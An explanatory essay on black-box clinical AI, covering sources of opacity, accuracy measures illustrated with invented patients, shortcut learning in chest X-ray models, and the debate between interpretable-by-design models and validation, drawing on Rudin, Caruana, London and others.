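# Black-box clinical AI: whether it must be explainable, and whether other AI systems can audit it

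## What makes a clinical AI system a black box

A black-box model is an AI system whose process for turning inputs into outputs people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because the model's owner keeps it secret. Many of the systems that diagnose disease, predict risk or recommend treatment in hospitals are black boxes. Doctors and nurses see the input (blood results, an X-ray, a typed question) and the output (a score, a label, a paragraph of advice), and have to decide how far to act on the output without seeing how the system produced it. Researchers disagree about how to solve this problem and whether it needs solving.

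### Three kinds of system

The simplest kind is a risk score that software computes from patient records. Epic Systems, a US vendor of electronic health records, supplies a model meant to give hospitals early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The 2018 version is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The 2022 version consists of gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small yes-or-no flowcharts, each of which corrects some of the errors of those before it. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the newer version, which gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different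 Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication among the inputs.

An image classifier takes a picture and returns the probability of a finding. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained one on chest X-rays. It was a convolutional neural network, which passes the image through successive layers of arithmetic. The network was small by present standards, with 6,963,081 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match the examples.

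Other clinical AI systems are built on large language models, which are networks with billions of parameters that produce text. Some only advise, such as by listing possible diagnoses when a doctor types in a case. Others can also change a patient's treatment. For example, if a patient with heart failure reports that she has gained two kilos since Sunday, the system might ask about her breathing, look up her last potassium result and raise the dose of her diuretic. ADVOCATE, a programme of the US health research agency ARPA-H, aims to produce agents of roughly this kind for heart patients. A language model will also give reasons for its advice if asked, but the same network generates those reasons, and they may not describe the computation that produced the advice.

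### Where the opacity comes from

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, list three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment, the reader's lack of technical training, and the size or complexity of the model. All three apply to the sepsis score. The 2018 version was about as simple as a statistical model gets, but outsiders could not read it because Epic treated it as proprietary. Had Epic published the weights, a nurse who never studied statistics would still have understood little from them. The 2022 version is more complex. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic's customers can obtain full details of how it was developed. Even with every flowchart, though, a reader would struggle to trace a score through the whole series.

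Disclosing how a model works removes the opacity caused by secrecy, and a statistics course removes much of the opacity caused by lack of training, so a model that only untrained people find opaque is not a black box in the usual sense. Neither disclosure nor training removes the opacity caused by complexity. An engineer with the parameters of the pneumonia network could print out every multiplication that led from an X-ray to its score, and nobody could understand the printout.

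Hatherley and colleagues use a distinction from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard to separate two kinds of opacity that complexity can cause. A model has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a particular output from a particular input. This happens because the model has more parameters than anyone can hold in short-term memory. A model has training opacity when experts cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data, because tiny changes in the data, even in the order of the examples, can lead to different parameters.

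A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. For example, a program might consist of a million tallies, such as how often patients with a given diagnosis developed sepsis. Anyone could recount a tally from the records, so there is no training opacity, but no one could follow a score that combines thousands of tallies. At the bedside, the pressing question is usually about inference, such as why this patient set off the alarm. Someone investigating a fault will also want to know what in the data caused it.

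### Explaining a model and checking it

An interpretable model is one that a person can read directly to see how each input changes the output, such as a scoring sheet that gives two points for a fast pulse and three for low blood pressure. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output, produced afterwards by a separate method that leaves the black box unchanged. Examples include saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and the results of LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed.

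Those methods give local explanations, which concern one output for one patient. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. For example, a partial dependence plot shows how the predicted risk changes as one input, such as age, increases. The scoring sheet provides both, because the sheet itself is the global explanation and the patient's points are the local one. A post-hoc explanation also raises the question of faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes.

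People can also check a model without explaining it. Validation tests its accuracy, and ideally its effect on patients, on people whose data were not used to train it. Wong and colleagues tested the newer sepsis score's accuracy by comparing its outputs with what happened in 227,091 hospital encounters across four US health systems. An audit is a systematic search for faults, before use or at intervals. The same study included one, which compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently in their own hospitals before deciding whether to use it, and recalculated its accuracy for every week of the study to see whether it was drifting. This is also closer to an audit than to monitoring, which checks individual outputs while the model is in use. A monitor might hold back an alert that rests on an impossible blood pressure reading, an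 error that weekly statistics would not catch.

### The measures, on ten invented patients

Most claims about accuracy are based on a few measures. Suppose a model predicts the risk of sepsis for ten patients and sounds an alert when the predicted risk is 50% or above.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Log-odds | Alert | Developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2.20 | yes | yes |
| B | 80% | 1.39 | yes | no |
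| C | 75% | 1.10 | yes | yes |
| D | 60% | 0.41 | yes | yes |
| E | 50% | 0.00 | yes | no |
| F | 30% | −0.85 | no | no |
| G | 20% | −1.39 | no | yes |
| H | 10% | −2.20 | no | no |
| I | 5% | −2.94 | no | no |
| J | 2% | −3.89 | no | no |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 4 in 10, or 40%. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model flags. It flagged A, C and D but missed G, so its sensitivity is 3 in 4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of well patients the model does not flag, here 4 in 6, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 3 in 5, or 60%.

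Positive predictive value is the measure that staff on a busy ward notice, and it depends heavily on prevalence. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used on 1,000 patients of whom only 40 develop sepsis, it flags 30 of the 40 but also raises false alarms for 320 of the other 960. Its positive predictive value drops from 60% to about 9%.

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. A risk of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. A risk of 50% means even odds and log-odds of zero. Logistic regression adds up the effects of its inputs on this scale. If a fever adds 0.69 to the log-odds, it doubles the odds for every patient, which would raise patient G's risk from 20% to 33% and patient E's from 50% to 67%.

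The C statistic measures only how well the predicted risks rank patients, regardless of the alert threshold. Pairing each of the 4 ill patients with each of the 6 well ones gives 24 pairs. The C statistic is the proportion of pairs in which the ill patient has the higher predicted risk, here 19 of 24, or 0.79. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, the C statistic equals the AUROC or AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold.

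*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the 2018 sepsis model, so at worst it did no better than chance. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the newer model. Their results also show that the AUROC alone is a poor guide to how a model performs on the ward. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the hospital with the highest AUROC (0.92) had a positive predictive value of 20%, while another with an AUROC of 0.85 had 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

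A model that ranks patients well by risk can still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks don't match the actual risks. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

### The X-ray models that learned the hospital

Opacity matters partly because a high AUROC does not guarantee that a model has learned to detect the disease. Zech and colleagues showed this with 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sites, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUROC was also much lower when it was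 tested on either training site alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

The odd result arises because, on the study's figures, nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined test set match an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a well one from the NIH. A model that can tell the hospitals apart can rank those pairs correctly without any information about the lungs. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, the AUROC was 0.861.

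This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. It stops working under distribution shift, when the patients or equipment differ from those in training. The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own.

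That result is not conclusive by itself because, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions, a network can encode the hospital or scanner without relying on it for the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues provided better evidence by assembling groups of 20,000 patients and varying only how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% had it at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but it is hard to see what besides the shortcut would produce that pattern.

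A model used in only one hospital could still rely on where an image was taken instead of signs of disease. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different makes of portable scanner and had different rates of pneumonia, and a network told their images apart every time. The emergency images were archived with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand.

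Another shortcut is to detect the treatment instead of the disease. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so drains appear in many X-rays of the condition, and a model that relies on them may miss patients who haven't been treated yet. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812, for the model the researchers studied, MedCLIP, a newer one that links images to the language of medical reports. But MedCLIP was overconfident, and its confidence on images with and without drains diverged in the later layers, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a shortcut. The evidence is thin because three of the five images they inspected by eye were labelled "no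 drain" but showed a drain. *RoentMod* (2025), a study in which researchers altered real X-rays to test diagnostic models, also suggests that current systems may still take shortcuts.

A readable model would have made the hospital shortcut visible. A logistic regression with the hospital as its only input would have added about 3.8 to the log-odds for Mount Sinai patients, and somebody would have asked why. In the network, the shortcut was somewhere among seven million parameters, and testing in Indiana and on the rebalanced groups exposed it.

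### Four answers

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* covers 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. They show neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

Some people would use only interpretable models for clinical decisions because the decisions are so serious. Others think thorough validation is enough, as it is for drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. Some object to black boxes on the grounds that clinicians and patients are owed reasons for each output, however accurate the model is. The last proposal is to have other AI systems audit the model before use and monitor it afterwards.

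The debate is partly about principle, above all whether a patient can properly consent to a decision that neither they nor their doctor can explain, and whether the doctor can answer for it. Much of the rest depends on evidence. If interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes, the case for tolerating black boxes is much weaker. If post-hoc explanations do not match the model, or do not help clinicians notice its errors, requiring explanations may produce only reassuring text and pictures. Validation has to catch the next shortcut before it affects patients in a hospital like Indiana's. An AI auditor is worth having only if it finds faults that people miss and does not fail in the same ways as the system it checks.

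## The case for models that are interpretable by design

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that where mistakes can ruin lives, as in medicine or criminal justice, people should find and use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She reasons that no post-hoc explanation can match a black-box model completely, and that an interpretable model that predicts just as accurately often exists.

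### Rudin's premises

The first premise is a matter of logic. An explanation that reproduced everything the black box computes would be the same model in readable form, and the hospital could discard the original. Any other explanation must differ from the model somewhere, and it is wrong there. For example, a surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the black box. If it agrees with the black box for 90% of patients, a doctor who relies on it gets a false account for the other 10% and can't tell which patients they are.

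Even a surrogate that always agrees with the model can mislead, because two models can reach the same output from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica imitated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it may not, because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and race correlates with age and criminal record, so a linear imitation could give race a weight that it never had in the original. Similarly, if the sickest patients are all on one ward, a surrogate for a sepsis score could attribute an alert to the ward when the score depended on a blood test.

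This premise is hard to dispute, but Rudin draws too much from it. She writes that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, nobody can trust the black box either. That doesn't follow, since a hospital may have good evidence from validation that the model predicts well. Some questions also need only a partial explanation, such as when a doctor only wants to know whether a score takes kidney function into account. Rudin acknowledges that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the shortcut in the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied. Researchers have to measure how far each method's explanations differ from the model in practice.

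It matters much more whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin's strongest claim is about structured data, such as tables whose columns have a natural meaning, like age or potassium. She says that once such data is well prepared, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Her team gained more by reading the results and correcting the errors they noticed in the data.

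Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that an accurate model can be simple. For a finite set of records, many different models will usually predict almost equally well. Rudin calls this collection of models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This theory is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that people will find one.

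Some of Rudin's evidence is weaker than it looks. The CORELS algorithm produced a list of three rules that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. But Rudin also says that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the comparison is between a simple model and a secret one, and is weak evidence about the value of complexity. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is better evidence. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models predicted default just as well, and one won a prize.

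Rudin ends by suggesting that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder rule would only require sellers to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Epic, for instance, would have to publish a scoring sheet's accuracy next to that of its boosted trees. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further. It questions whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box and complains that most people never try to build an interpretable model.

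An interpretable model also makes it easier to use information that the model lacks. For example, a nurse may know that a patient stopped taking her tablets on Friday. If the model is a scoring sheet, the nurse can see that this is missing and allow for it. With a black box, the nurse can't tell whether the score already reflects it.

### When the less accurate model may help patients more

Rudin thinks people rarely have to choose between interpretability and accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) defends interpretable models even where they are less accurate. It replies to the philosopher Alex John London, who had called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because, he argued, any loss of accuracy puts patients at risk.

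Proponents of interpretable models point out that accuracy on a test set helps a patient only if a clinician acts on the output, and acts well. Experts tend to reject an algorithm's advice once they have seen it make even minor mistakes, and they are also more likely to reject it if it seems opaque. If doctors ignore a black box, nobody benefits from its extra accuracy. Designers therefore have a reason to build interpretable models even if doctors' preference for them is a prejudice.

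An interpretable model that detects fewer cases than a black box could still get more patients treated early if doctors act on a larger share of its alerts. In an invented example, a black box flags 90 of every 100 patients with sepsis and doctors act on 60% of those alerts, so 54 patients get early treatment. An interpretable model flags 84, doctors act on 75% of the alerts, and 63 patients get early treatment.

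Hatherley and his co-authors add that some clinicians don't need great accuracy. They cite interviews in which a pathologist wanted the AI only to point out suspicious areas, which the pathologist would then examine. A clinician who uses a model this way may care more about why it picked an area than about how often it is right.

Different invented numbers could easily favor the more accurate model. Doctors who trust a readable model more may also follow its mistakes more often. The paper argues its case but offers no trial in which the less accurate model led to better outcomes. Patients may not share the preference for interpretability. In a citizens' jury study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. The paper accepts that black boxes could bring substantial benefits and rejects only a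 blanket preference for accuracy.

### How an additive model works

In logistic regression, each input's effect on the log-odds follows a straight line, so every extra year of age adds the same amount. A generalised additive model adds up the effects in the same way, but it allows each of them to follow a curve:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

Here b is the baseline, x₁ is an input such as age, and f₁ is the curve that converts age into log-odds. Because the model only adds the curves, a person can see everything an input contributes by looking at its curve.

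In an invented example, a model calculates a pneumonia patient's log-odds of death by adding terms to a baseline of −3.0. Her age adds 1.0, her low blood pressure adds 0.6 and her history of asthma subtracts 0.5, for a total of −1.9. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), so her risk of death is 13%. Without the asthma term, the total is −1.4 and the risk is 20%. Anyone who doubts that asthma protects people from pneumonia can see exactly how much that term lowers her risk.

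Simple addition fails when the effect of one input depends on another. Cancer, for example, may be more dangerous at some ages than at others. Some additive models therefore include a few terms for pairs of inputs, and people can read each term as a heat map.

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that learns its curves by boosting, the method used for Epic's 2022 sepsis score. In ordinary boosted trees, one small flowchart can combine age, a blood result and a diagnosis, which makes their effects hard to separate. An explainable boosting machine limits each flowchart to one input or one pair of inputs, so adding up the flowcharts that use only age gives the age curve.

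### The asthma term

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the example that people most often cite in favour of interpretable models. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

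The researchers also tried a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who needed that treatment to survive.

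The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They rejected the networks anyway, because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma effect too, but the researchers could see the weight and change it by hand.

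Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise terms on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 46 inputs, and the fitting procedure kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Asthma again appeared protective, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another account of the work, adds that the old neural network had probably also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease.

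The odd shape of the heart-rate curve also led the researchers to a quirk in the data. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled the data had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

Correcting a bad term is harder than finding one. Deleting the asthma term treats asthma as irrelevant, though asthmatic patients are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. Experts can instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk. Changing it from −0.5 to +0.5 would make the invented patient's risk 29%. But the experts would have to choose the number using their own judgement, because nobody can estimate it from data in which asthmatic patients usually went to intensive care.

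Whether the term needs correcting depends on how people will use the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original version correct for a health insurer, presumably because an insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients usually get. A doctor deciding who needs that care can't safely use the original version.

### Accuracy on tables of patient data

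Caruana and colleagues compared their additive models with black boxes on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. More recently, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, compared four kinds of model trained on data from the International Stroke Trial. The models used 25 facts that doctors recorded when patients joined the trial in the 1990s to predict how the patients would be six months later. The study's main aim was to test whether a language model could audit such models, but Liu and Yang also reported each model's accuracy on 7,578 patients who joined the trial later than those in the training data.

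| C statistic | Caruana and colleagues: death from pneumonia | Caruana and colleagues: readmission | Liu and Yang: death or dependency after stroke | Liu and Yang: death after stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 | – | – |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 | – | – |
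| Boosting | 0.849 | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Neural network | – | – | 0.791 | 0.789 |

(A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The additive model with pairs in the stroke study is an explainable boosting machine.)

The additive model with pairs was the best or practically tied for best on every task. The 2015 comparison did not include a neural network, but in the 1990s neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

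Logistic regression did less well in the 2015 study. Its AUROC was 0.014 below the best model's on pneumonia and 0.031 below on readmission, partly because doctors had divided age and other continuous inputs into bands for it. When the researchers gave the additive model the same bands, its AUROC fell by about 0.01. In the stroke study, logistic regression did not fall behind the best model, but Liu and Yang had built it with unusual care, allowing three inputs to follow curves and choosing two interactions in advance.

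The stroke results come from a single trial with old data, and the neural networks were small, with at most two hidden layers of 32 units. Still, the four kinds of model differed by at most 0.005, which is too little to justify giving up readability. On tables of patient data, the evidence favours Rudin's premise as long as the interpretable model is flexible enough. A simple model can be much less accurate, as in the 1990s comparison of 0.77 with 0.86, so a hospital that wants a scoring sheet should first check on its own patients how much accuracy it would lose.

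### Models for images

When a model reads an X-ray, its inputs are pixels, and a curve showing how the brightness of one pixel affects the prediction would be useless to a radiologist. Designers therefore keep a neural network to process the image and make only the last part of the computation readable.

Rudin describes one such design, the prototype network. During training, the network picks out parts of training images that are typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely each part resembles each prototype, multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a total for each class, which determines the answer. The prototypes and similarities are part of this calculation, not a post-hoc explanation of it. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes their designers had built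 them from.

Barnett and colleagues applied the idea to breast cancer in 2021. Their model, described in Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), judges whether a mass in a mammogram is malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of masses in some of the training images, and the training procedure penalised the network for relying on confounding information elsewhere in the image. For a new mammogram, the model highlights a region and compares it with prototypical edges. Radiologists reached an AUROC of 0.91, about seven points higher than the model.

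Grote considers this close to the radiologists' performance, but the gap is far bigger than any between the models in the stroke study. He also finds it unclear how an unconstrained deep network would compare, and without that comparison we can't tell whether interpretability reduced accuracy. Some researchers have reported black boxes that outperform the average radiologist at reading mammograms, though a later review criticised the methods of such studies.

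A concept-based model first estimates named findings from the image, then uses them to reach a diagnosis. For example, a network might estimate how likely a mass is to have a spiky edge and to contain calcium deposits, and a short formula would then convert those estimates into a risk of cancer. A radiologist who disagrees about the edge could correct that estimate and see the risk change. But the formula can't use signs that the designers left off the list, even useful ones. Barnett's model partly resembles this design because its prototypes show a feature that radiologists already look for.

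BagNet, a 2019 design, is closer to an additive model. It scores small patches of the image and combines the scores linearly, so a person can see how much each patch contributed. Grote reports that it came close to the best networks of the time on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, but this doesn't show how well it would perform on clinical images.

All these models still contain a part that nobody can interpret. A prototype network can show a radiologist that it matched a mass to an earlier cancer, but a deep network computes the similarity, which might depend on the contrast of the scan. Grote calls such hybrids moderately interpretable, as opposed to strongly interpretable models such as regressions and decision trees. He asks whether building a map of important regions into the last layers of a network makes any difference compared with adding it afterwards. Rudin would answer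 that the built-in map is faithful because the model uses it to reach its output. That is true of the last step, but the earlier layers are as opaque as in any other network.

In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, a thesis that defends the use of black boxes, Mishra doubts that interpretable models can keep up with them. Designers rely on human understanding of the disease to build interpretable models, and Mishra expects that understanding to grow more slowly than data and computing power. The objection is weaker for tabular data, where the additive model learned its curves from the data without any theory of pneumonia. It is more serious for images, which Mishra thinks a model of restricted complexity is unlikely to classify as well as a deep network. The mammography result does little to show otherwise.

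Grote responds that the most accurate models' lead may be partly illusory because some of them fit the quirks of a particular benchmark. He expects constrained models to be more stable when they move to another hospital, and he prefers a model that works reasonably well everywhere to one that is excellent in some conditions and terrible in others. But he presents this stability as a prospect rather than an established result, and he accepts that a new design could prove him wrong about accuracy.

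### Misreading a readable model

The asthma rule was easy to catch because every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous, but a misleading term for an obscure blood test might look reasonable. People can easily think of a story to explain a clear graph, whether or not the pattern is real. In the pneumonia model, the risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they also say that the second jump could be an artefact.

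Readers can also miss visible faults. Grote cites a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggesting that people struggle to spot glitches even in quite simple interpretable models, because there is too much information to take in. The readmission model had 4,456 terms. A model that large may be interpretable in principle, but nobody on a ward will read it all. Caruana and colleagues presented only the six largest terms for each of three patients, and say that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one person. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once.

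Defenders of the additive model can reply that a black box may have learned the same misleading patterns, and that people are even less likely to find them there. That is a good argument for the additive model over a black box of equal accuracy. The additive model still needs validation, though, because it can be wrong in ways that look sensible on a graph.

### The cost of building one

An interpretable model can take more work than a black box. Rudin describes the task for a list of rules as minimising

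share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Finding the best list is hard because the number of possible models is so large. A scoring sheet with 10 inputs, each worth a whole number of points from −10 to 10, can take about 17 trillion forms. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to make a scoring system by hand. Newer algorithms can solve such problems in minutes if the number of inputs is moderate, but somebody still has to decide what would count as readable in that field of medicine, and many organisations have no one with the training.

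Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile because an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. But the company pays for that time, while a flawed model harms the patient. A company that charges for each prediction would also struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

### Language models

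Nobody has built an interpretable equivalent of a large language model. An additive model needs a fixed list of inputs and returns a number, so it couldn't replace a system that reads a heart patient's message about her swollen ankles, asks her a question and adjusts her prescription. Rudin's proposed rule wouldn't prevent a hospital from using such a system, because the rule forbids a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well.

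Designers could still use an interpretable model for part of the job. The language model might extract the patient's weight, potassium level and symptoms from the conversation, and an additive model could then calculate whether she needs to see a doctor today. A nurse could check that calculation line by line. But if the patient wrote that she now sleeps upright in a chair, and the language model recorded that she wasn't breathless, the additive model would calculate her risk from the wrong information.

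## The case for validation instead of explanation

No interpretable model performs as well as a black box at open-ended conversation, or perhaps on many kinds of medical image. A hospital that wants to use the black box needs a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on understanding how it works. Many philosophers, doctors and computer scientists think thorough testing is enough, and that medicine has always worked this way.

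### Treatments that nobody could explain

Alex John London, the philosopher who wrote of a "lethal prejudice", begins by comparing medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold a load because they know nearly all the relevant causes and can calculate their effects. London thinks people are wrong to expect the same of doctors, because doctors know too little about how the body works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and nobody is sure why it works.

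He also describes cases in which a convincing explanation did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Another theory led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group.

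Doctors' judgement is opaque too. Patients often differ from trial participants, so doctors adjust for age or other illnesses, and they can't always say what they base the adjustment on. London compares this to a neural network in the doctor's head, and adds that it is easier to measure a program's accuracy than a doctor's.

McCoy and colleagues make a similar argument from evidence-based medicine, which generally ranks trial results above reasoning about mechanisms. They compare the demand for explainable AI to a demand for mechanisms. In their view, an explanation is valuable only as a means to something else, such as better performance or more trust, and machine learning can be evidence-based without being explainable.

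London's examples support a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. They show that doctors shouldn't rely on an untested explanation, but they don't show that an explanation is useless when combined with testing. Knowing the mechanism helps most with patients who differ from those in the trials. A doctor who knows that the kidneys clear a drug can lower the dose for someone with kidney failure, even if the trial excluded such people. A doctor using a black box has much less information to guide decisions about an unusual patient.

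London has a better point about the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. In the records used to train the model, every patient's outcome depended on the care they received, whether or not they had asthma. So correcting the asthma term wouldn't make the model a guide to who needs treatment, but people might use it as one because they can read its terms. London would instead specify exactly which decision a model is for, test it on that decision and restrict it to that use.

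### Ersatz understanding

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that clinicians cannot judge whether an output is right by reading an explanation of it. Explanations can help developers and auditors understand broadly how a model works, it says, but are too unreliable or superficial to guide a decision about one patient. The paper calls instead for rigorous validation, both where the developers trained the model and elsewhere.

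The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi argued that doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data came from a different population than their patients. Testing the model on patients like theirs can show directly whether it works for them.

Post-hoc explanations give people the false impression that they understand a model, when the explanation may not be the real reason for its output. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) calls this "ersatz understanding". The explanations may not help anyone assign blame after a mistake either, because a modern system can chain several black boxes together, and an investigator would have to combine partial explanations of each.

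A rule requiring explanations could also make models less accurate. If regulators approved only models that a simpler model can imitate closely, developers would have to avoid the most complex ones. Babic and colleagues accept that this would reduce accuracy only slightly when the data are a few well-structured patient records, but they expect a larger loss with images and genetic sequences.

They want regulators to ask how well a device performs in the hands of its intended users, and to require clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. They also suggest letting people change the inputs to see how the output changes. For example, a specialist in newborn care and a couple expecting an extremely premature baby could use a decision aid this way to explore the risks of resuscitation.

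Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one, they think it should use an interpretable model, even if that model is less accurate. The patients who miss out can then see that the hospital applied rules it had fixed in advance.

### Believing an output without understanding it

This position is based on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. For example, someone who recognises a friend's face is justified in believing that it is her, even if they can't say how they recognised her. Grote calls the medical version a consistency argument, because it applies the same standards of evidence to AI as to other medical interventions.

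Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a version called computational reliabilism, which relies on four kinds of evidence:

- Verification and validation check that the software performs the intended calculation and that its results match the world.
- Robustness analysis checks that small changes in the inputs or assumptions don't produce very different results.
- The track record covers how similar methods have succeeded or failed before.
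- Expert knowledge helps people build the system and judge whether its results make sense.

A hospital could check a sepsis score by comparing past scores with what happened to the patients, and by testing whether a trivial change in one blood result makes the score jump. It could also find out how similar scores did elsewhere and ask specialists to review the inputs. None of this requires tracing a score through thousands of flowcharts.

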